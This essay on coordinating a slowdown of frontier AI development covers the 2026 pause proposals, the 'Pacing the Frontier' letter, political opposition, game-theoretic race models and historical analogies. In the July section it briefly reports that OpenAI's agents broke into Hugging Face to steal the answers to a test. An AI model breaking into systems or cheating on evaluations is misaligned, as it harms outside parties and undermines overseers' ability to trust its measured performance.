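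Lawmakers also had trouble knowing what to write. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He now wants binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government power to block a model. He worries that policymakers are at least a year behind, but he would put off much stricter rules until AI becomes more like nuclear material than like aeroplanes. If that happens soon, Congress might need another few years when it has the least time. He proposes laying the foundations early so that governments can react faster.

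One branch of one government can stop an AI release within weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration's export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. The administration did this with few published rules. However, stopping releases in one country is much easier than stopping development in several.

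### June 2026: two companies ask for a way to slow down

In 2026, leading developers whose heads had warned publicly about AI for years also called for a way to slow down, which makes a fairly good test of these ideas. On June 4, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was speeding up the company's own research, and argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree beforehand on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who was in the lead.

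OpenAI had published its own position a day earlier, so it was not replying to Anthropic. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reported OpenAI's view that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must set the rules. Four days after Anthropic's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. The same post listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals.

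Anthropic wrote mainly about developers who check on one another and OpenAI mainly about governments, but their positions were compatible. Within a week, the two bitter rivals had both written that they wanted a way to slow down together, but neither had slowed down.

Many people doubted that Anthropic's call for a pause was sincere. Outlook Business quoted David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, accusing Anthropic of racing ahead while asking the government "to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Anthropic was promoting an option it did not plan to take, with its share sale in mind. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for the sale only days before. None of this proves bad faith, but suspicion does damage even when it is unfair, because competitors who take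 a call for a pause to be advertising learn nothing from it about what the company would do.

### July: the staff sign a letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Soon afterwards, on July 28, employees of the leading developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools the world would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

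The number of signatories depends on the day. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first evening, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273 two days later, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on August 2. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some employees still thought it risky to be seen agreeing.

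The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a tally that put them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough, since the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. People who did not sign may also have agreed with the letter or never have heard of it. But the signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

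The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares, who wants a halt, complained that the wording was so soft that "emerging risks" could mean either today's misbehaving models or the end of humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, because it allowed people who disagreed about the size of the danger to sign.

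When people cannot agree on the reasons, a practical way round the discursive dilemma is to look for a conclusion that all of them accept for reasons of their own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorised agreement. It gets people to sign, but it postpones their disagreement. People who want the ability to halt AI development because they fear different emergencies will probably disagree about when to use it.

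In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he signed simply because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. It is harder to suspect a thousand employees of insincerity than one chief executive who could profit from selling shares, though many of the employees presumably own shares too.

### September: the chief executives agree, and the president does not

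Early in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that at about the same time Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety called the recent incidents a warning shot and urged the laboratories to work together. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

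In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He had not always favoured slowing down. He thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He says it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

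Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him within a day. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, and gave safety work as one of the reasons (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed work but the direction was right. They were agreeing to something fairly modest. Altman explained that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

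The White House refused the next day. Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reported that Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". On Monday Trump added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

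Huamani reports three views from within the industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that every laboratory already has the incentive and ability to move at a safe pace by itself. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted no new laws, because "the market forces are already there". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic outside the industry, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous and concluded that the industry should not set its own pace, least of all the company that was winning.

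These objections to slowing down differ, so a reply that satisfied one critic would do little for the others. Trump doubted the danger, Johnson doubted that China would wait, Sacks and Zuckerberg saw no need for coordination, and Karpf wanted different people in charge. Sacks had a point, since a company can always slow its own work without permission. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But competition law may well forbid rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products, and Amodei says that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

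### What the public wants

Most Americans already favoured caution in 2025. Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 US adults that spring, and 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible. In an autumn poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent thought that people should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and chose the questions, so its figures are open to some doubt, but Gallup's findings were similar.

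Polls like these do not show that the public has decided on a halt. Most people in Gallup's survey also thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. As with the council of three, a majority on each question need not add up to a policy, and people give up nothing by answering a pollster. Few Americans named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters prefer caution but will not base their votes on it. Congress remained divided and inactive in September, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant legislation unlikely before a major incident.

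### What changed once the agreement was public

By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed slower development, and each knew that the others had. This changed some things. Within days, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects advanced AI very soon, had already become more optimistic that people would choose wisely, largely because of the July letter.

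The companies did not jointly change the pace of development. OpenAI paused parts of its work after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November, but each acted alone. Congress passed no law, and no Chinese developer joined in.

In Rubinstein's game a public announcement would have been enough, because Ann and Bob want the same thing and doubt only whether the message arrived. In 2026 the companies announced only that they would slow down if others did. If they all make that promise, they can keep it without any of them slowing down. Someone still has to name a date, a limit and a way to check, and the July signatories were asking the government to develop tools for this because they did not yet exist. The publicity also spread discouraging news. By September everyone knew that the president, the Speaker and the head of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

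### Do only a handful of people need to agree?

In April, Katja Grace's *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) questioned whether coordination is as hard as people assume. The people supposedly trapped in the race include Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who have all said that AI might be enormously dangerous. They are rich, clever and powerful, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four of them got together and decided they wanted one. She accepts that they would also need the leader of China, but wonders what the obstacle is. She suggests that they may have nothing he wants, or that nobody may have seriously tried.

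Five months later all four had publicly endorsed slowing down. Their endorsements took one essay and a weekend, which supports her argument. They also make her complaint about effort harder to dismiss, because endorsing an essay on social media takes much less effort than negotiating a pause. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and signed the July letter, also thinks an agreement could start with only the United States and China.

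One reply is that these people's power depends partly on other people's support. A chief executive who stopped developing AI might soon lose the backing of the board, the investors or the staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all of the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff prevailed even though the board formally had the final say. This reply is weaker if many employees also want a slowdown, but the July letter showed only that some of them want the option of one.

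It is also unclear who belongs to the handful. Grace's four did not include the president or Zuckerberg, whose company could move up if the leaders paused. If Meta joined, the next company down would matter more. The four chief executives may not want the same thing either. Amodei wants to slow down in a way that preserves the American lead, and no leader of China is likely to agree to that. So Grace is probably right that the number of people is not by itself the obstacle, but even five people would have to want the same agreement and be able to bind the organisations they lead.

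### The recombinant DNA moratorium

A small profession did once agree to halt some of its research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a committee of eleven scientists under Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* and other journals, asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and giving them DNA from animal viruses.

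As far as anybody knows, researchers complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments were still ruled out. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

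The biologists avoided most of the difficulties above. Berg's committee published its request in journals that everybody in the field read, so each laboratory knew that the others knew about it. The request covered a few experiments and would last only until a conference that was already being planned, so a sceptic gave up little by complying. The field was small enough for gossip to largely replace inspection. The signatories included Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were among the people best able to do the experiments. They were giving up their own work for a few months, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* asked a government to prepare tools for slowing everyone.

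The moratorium also has critics. The experiments proved much safer than many had feared, and James Watson later regretted signing the letter. But nobody could have been sure in 1974 that the experiments were safe, and the delay was short.

AI developers would find it hard to copy the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Universities and public institutes did almost all of that research. Herbert Boyer helped found Genentech, the first company built on the technique, in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. AI developers would have to stop their main business, and they could not promise investors that a conference would let them resume after seven months, as the Asilomar conference did for biologists.

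## Rivals who would both prefer to stop

The biologists who put off their experiments in 1974 risked little if a colleague elsewhere carried on. An AI developer that stops could lose its business to one that continues, and a country could lose much more. In July 2026 Axios called the leading companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because they might all be safer if they slowed down together, but any that slowed down alone would risk defeat. Many people describe the AI race this way, and it matters whether they are right because rivals in some other kinds of game can stop much more easily.

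### One example and four games

In the earlier example, a single planner faced a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and research cut that risk by a tenth each year. The planner's best choice was to wait eight years. Now suppose two rivals, A and B, face the same choice. Each decides whether to rush (build now) or wait eight years, without knowing what the other will do. If AI goes well, whoever builds it first gets 100 and the other gets 20. If it goes badly, both get 0. A rival that rushes alone is sure to build it first. If both rush or both wait, each has an even chance of being first, so each gets an average of 60 if AI goes well.

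After eight years the chance of success has risen from 80 to 91.4 percent, and the delay has reduced the value of success to 92.3 percent of what it was. The payoffs are therefore:

- Both wait: 60 × 0.914 × 0.923 = 50.6 each.
- Both rush: 60 × 0.8 = 48 each.
- One rushes alone: 100 × 0.8 = 80 for the one that rushes, and 20 × 0.8 = 16 for the one that waits.

If B waits, A gets 80 by rushing and 50.6 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 48 by rushing and 16 by waiting. So A does better by rushing whatever B does. B can reason the same way, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma: both rush and get 48, although both would have preferred to wait and get 50.6.

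With these numbers, an agreement to wait would be fragile. Each rival would gain only 2.6 points from it, but either could gain 29.4 by breaking it. There is also only one round, so neither could punish the other later.

The game changes with the risk. Call the risk of building now p, and suppose that eight years of research still cut it to 43 percent of its original size. Rushing alone is then worth 100 − 100p. If both wait, each gets 60 × 0.923 × (1 − 0.43p), which is about 55.4 − 23.8p. Waiting is the better reply to a rival who waits if

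55.4 − 23.8p > 100 − 100p

which is true when p is more than 44.6 / 76.2, or about 59 percent. Above that level the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to cooperate. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Neither rival now wants to rush while the other waits. But if one rushes, the other should still rush too, since an even chance of winning is better than certain defeat. So they might both wait or both rush, and in either case neither would gain by changing course alone.

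At a risk of 60 percent, a rival that waits gets 41.1 if the other also waits and 8 if the other rushes. A rival that rushes gets 40 if the other waits and 24 if the other also rushes. Each should therefore wait only if it is at least 94 percent sure that the other will. At a risk of 70 percent it needs to be 58 percent sure, and at 80 percent only 33 percent. A stag hunt just above the risk threshold is nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

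The threshold also depends on how bad it is to lose. If the loser gets 60 instead of 20, the average prize is 80, and waiting together is worth about 73.8 − 31.8p. The game then becomes a stag hunt once the risk reaches about 38 percent. Rivals who would find each other's victory tolerable can therefore agree to wait at a much lower risk.

With the original prizes and a risk below about 13 percent, both rivals would rather rush together than wait together, so neither has a reason to agree to wait. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe may look like a defector in a prisoner's dilemma, but would refuse to slow down even if they could fully trust the rival's promise to do the same.

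In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. In an AI race of this kind, each side wants to rush only if the other waits. The example turns into chicken if racing side by side makes both rivals careless enough. Suppose the loser gets 60, and a rival that rushes alone still runs a 20 percent risk. Waiting while the other rushes is then worth 48, and rushing together is worth less than that once it pushes the risk above 40 percent. If the loser gets only 20, the risk would have to exceed 73 percent before either side preferred to wait. The danger in chicken is that each side tries to commit itself first, for example by spending heavily on data centres, in the hope that the other will back down.

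### Races that wear away safety

Developers can also decide how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, which much of the later work builds on. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, they find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

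Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. However, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n. Each team therefore chooses

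s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety, while a high μ raises it, because cutting corners matters less when ability decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2, so that teams can differ in ability by up to twice what a team would gain by dropping every precaution:

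| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams and extra enmity make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. More surprisingly, information about capabilities can also make it more dangerous. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts its precautions as far as it must to stay ahead of the second team, which leaves hardly any if the second team is close behind. Teams without this information don't know when they are close, so they don't cut precautions in response.

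More teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams would usually help.

The information result is hard to apply to AI companies, because they already know a lot about each other. Outsiders rank their models within days of release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic has allowed to assess its models, found in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Rivals who want to stop also need to know what the others are doing, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes agreements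 harder to reach. Their model can't represent an agreement to stop, because it assumes that somebody always builds the AI and lets the teams choose only how carefully to build it.

### When pausing is in a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can pause, an option Armstrong's teams lacked. Each state decides whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of losing control of it, or to pause and make it safe. Racing makes a state slightly faster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if the other wins safely, so W measures the winner's advantage. If either loses control, both get −C. In Armstrong's model a disaster was only as bad as losing to the bitterest enemy, but here C can be as large as the states think the harm would be.

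A state should pause, given that the other pauses, if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ is the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. For two evenly matched states, with a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races.

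If σ doubles to 0.2, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A state has less reason to race if it is unsure whether it would reach superintelligence first. Pausing is also easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, as in the two-rival example.

A country that is behind may be harder to persuade to pause than the country in front, even if both fear a catastrophe equally. Suppose one state leads by a little more than the boost from racing. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader is willing to pause, whatever the other does, once C passes about 1.4. The follower keeps racing unless C exceeds about 3.6, because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

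These results depend on Roussel and colleagues' generous assumptions that a pause removes all the risk, that the delay loses no value, and that one of the states still gets superintelligence afterwards. In the two-rival example, waiting loses almost 8 percent of the value and leaves nearly half of the risk, so the case for waiting is weaker. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but anyone can change the assumptions and redo the calculations.

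They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing examples such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the international summits that followed. That evidence is weaker now, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and called the warnings exaggerated in September 2026. Chief executives have become more worried, but C in the model is the cost as the state's decision-makers see it.

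### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He takes the danger seriously but thinks hopes for a treaty are fanciful. He argues that a government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. Each side would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would expect the same of the other. He adds that countries have struggled to keep climate treaties, which look much easier.

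*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, quotes a sharper version of the argument from the writer Hunter Ash. A country can deter its rivals with nuclear weapons it never uses, because it could retaliate. But if superintelligence takes over as soon as somebody switches it on, building it amounts to using it, and a country that had kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that racing makes sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

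*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out four conditions that the case for racing requires. Developers must be able to build very powerful AI soon. That AI must give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning they could take control of the world if they tried. A country's security must depend on who gets that advantage, and somebody else must be racing or likely to race. The paper also lists some supporting arguments for racing: the benefits of AI would arrive sooner, alignment researchers need advanced models to study, and an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a huge one.

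If all of this is true, the case for racing is strong, because a country that lost would be permanently at the winner's mercy. The remaining risk of catastrophe counts against racing, but a country that expects its rival to build anyway would still face that risk if it waited.

### The replies

The August post accepts that losing would be terrible and denies that this makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Its model compares everything with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, worth 0. Winning is worth W, losing is equally bad, and doom costs D. If q is the chance of doom, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. When the other side does not build, a country should therefore hold back if

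q > W / (W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Ash's 50 percent would be right only if doom were as bad as winning is good. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses if nobody builds.

This last point applies only to a permanent halt. In the two-rival example, both sides build after eight years and one of them still loses, so the threshold fell from 59 to 38 percent when losing became less painful. A country might accept a permanent halt but refuse a pause because it expects to lose the race that follows.

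The gap between 10 and 59 percent comes from a difference in values. The example's scale sets doom at 0 and winning at 100. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the August model's values on that scale are 90 for the world without superintelligence and 80 for losing, so winning is only slightly better than never building. Somebody who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might put today's world at 10, and would then build alone at any risk below 90 percent. One commenter on the post similarly objected that fast progress could let a person in power live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The writer replied that government leaders do not usually count that benefit, though the heads of AI companies might.

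The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that the race might be closer to a stag hunt. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance of extinction if you rush to build superintelligence, 60 percent if your competitor does, and 10 percent if you both go slowly. If your competitor is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too, since that lowers the risk and gives you a better chance of winning. But if your competitor is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If survival is worth 100 to you when you win, 20 when your competitor wins and 60 when you share the success, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and going slowly together is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. Going slowly is worth slightly more here only because it reduces the risk so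 much.

Carlsmith points out that expectations matter a great deal in a stag hunt. If American leaders keep saying that China is bound to race, and act accordingly, Chinese leaders have good reason to race. He does not claim that, in reality, slowing down is the better choice without enforcement. Some actors may think the danger is unreal, and they would race whatever the others did and refuse even a perfectly reliable agreement.

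Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant the assumptions behind the case for racing, but argue that racing is still a bad bet because it brings many catastrophic risks besides a takeover by misaligned AI. Somebody could misuse an obedient AI to dominate the world. Rapid disruption could cause social systems to fail one after another, or people might gradually hand over so much control to machines that they could no longer take it back. And a country that expected to lose everything might go to war to stop its rival from finishing. A larger expected advantage for the winner makes racing more attractive, but it also raises the risk of such a war.

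They think racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but that nobody can be certain of this and each country can influence what the other does. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the rival's choice as fixed, but it does not fully answer Aschenbrenner, who worries that each side will fear the other's breakout even if both would rather not break out. In the stag hunt at 60 percent, a 7 percent suspicion is enough to make both rush.

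So people who agree about the probability of catastrophe may disagree about which game they are in. At a 20 percent risk, the two-rival example is a prisoner's dilemma, while the August model is a stag hunt as long as doom is more than four times as bad as winning is good. People may disagree about how good today's world is, how much safer a delay would make AI, and whether the loser could live with the outcome. No formula can settle these questions, so it is overconfident to call the AI race a classic case of any one game.

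### What one company can do alone

Carlsmith distinguishes collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of an agreement or rule, from restraint that one actor can exercise alone. A company with a lead can "burn" it by slowing down until the others catch up and using the time for safety work. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. But the size of the lead limits how long a company can slow down before the others catch up, and dropping out leaves the remaining competitors as dangerous as before.

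In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it would extend the delay if its safety and security were not good enough by then. According to The Straits Times, the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable.

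The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these steps would gain. Lifland reports that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime and much of what the company learns will go into the model when training starts. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

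Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's model predicts that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the race is so close. He and Lifland are measuring different things, and both may be right. A company that is two months ahead and delays by six weeks risks most of its lead and gives the world a couple of extra days, which helps explain why few companies volunteer.

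Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver should stop. He now thought 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50. Even over six generations of models, 14-day waits would total only twelve weeks. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the training delay was real, since a company might have a gap between training runs anyway. One of them replied that a staff member would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly.

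A commenter on the same post, RogerDearnaley, used illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's choice not to stop completely. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but every company can make it by assuming that it is more careful than its rivals, and those assumptions can't all be true.

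Amodei hopes that a careful company can pull the others along, in what he calls a Race to the Top. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. This adds a reward for being careful, and it works best for cheap precautions that recruits or customers can see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that its progress pushes others to race as well. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He thinks the tradeoff has been worthwhile so far, but nobody can observe what the other companies would have done without Anthropic.

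The companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down, but this already carries a legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit from September, soon after the chief executives had endorsed pacing. It accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could have harmed paying subscribers. Whatever a court decides, a company's lawyers now have a reason to advise against anything that looks like a joint pause. A rule that the government imposed on everybody would not raise this concern. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day Anthropic announced its delay.

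### The Montreal Protocol

Governments can also change the incentives rivals face, and the treaty that saved the ozone layer is the usual example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Every country would benefit if the others gave up CFCs, whether or not it did so itself. And if only some countries cut production, factories could move to the rest.

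In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to stop almost completely. The treaty also required members to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later to refuse those countries' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty would lose more foreign suppliers and customers as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these measures turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each country wants to join if enough others do. The treaty would take effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, to protect the first to join.

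Suppose that, in the two-rival example, a rival that waits can impose a penalty of 30 on one that rushes. Rushing alone now brings 80 − 30 = 50, slightly less than the 50.6 from waiting together. If both rush, neither can punish the other, and each still gets 48. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even at a risk of only 20 percent.

The treaty also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to pay for helping those countries switch to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. The parties rarely had to carry out their threats.

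Trade measures were only one reason for this success, and may not have been the main one. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost them even if no other country acted, so the United States was never in a prisoner's dilemma. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes.

Advanced chips are the best candidate for an AI equivalent of the Montreal restrictions, since most of their suppliers are in the United States or allied countries. Carlsmith also sees this supply chain as an important source of leverage. But current US export controls deny China the best chips however it behaves, whereas a country could escape the Montreal restrictions by joining the treaty. An AI version would have to offer chips, or access to the best models, to countries that accepted limits and let others verify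 their compliance.

Few people in Washington would welcome that offer, because a shipment of advanced chips would help a country to race if it later changed its mind, whereas a refrigerator does not help its owner to break an ozone treaty. Withholding chips is also becoming a weaker threat, now that a Chinese company has trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips. And a country that expected a decisive strategic advantage might not care about trade penalties unless they hurt before the race was over, since it could ignore them after it had won.

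Sharing the prize might serve the same purpose as the fund for poorer countries. In the example, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 20 percent risk if the winner gives the loser about 37 of its 100 points, leaving them with 63 and 57. The rivals would need to agree on these nearly equal shares before either knew who would win. But a winner powerful enough to dominate the world could break the agreement and keep everything.

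Another advantage of the ozone treaty was that chemists could find replacements for CFCs. Some people hope for a similar substitute in AI. Carlsmith describes a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to give up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high ability, and instead build "tool AI" that does narrower jobs under human direction. Carlsmith expects this to involve more sacrifice than its supporters hope. Most people never noticed which gas cooled their refrigerator, but a company that had to replace its AI agents with tools would need people to operate those tools.

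## Why one willing builder is enough

A halt can fail even without rivalry. Suppose every AI developer cared only about the common good and had promised to avoid any step that would do more harm than good. Each would still have to judge which steps those were. If any of them could act alone, the most optimistic would in effect decide for everybody.

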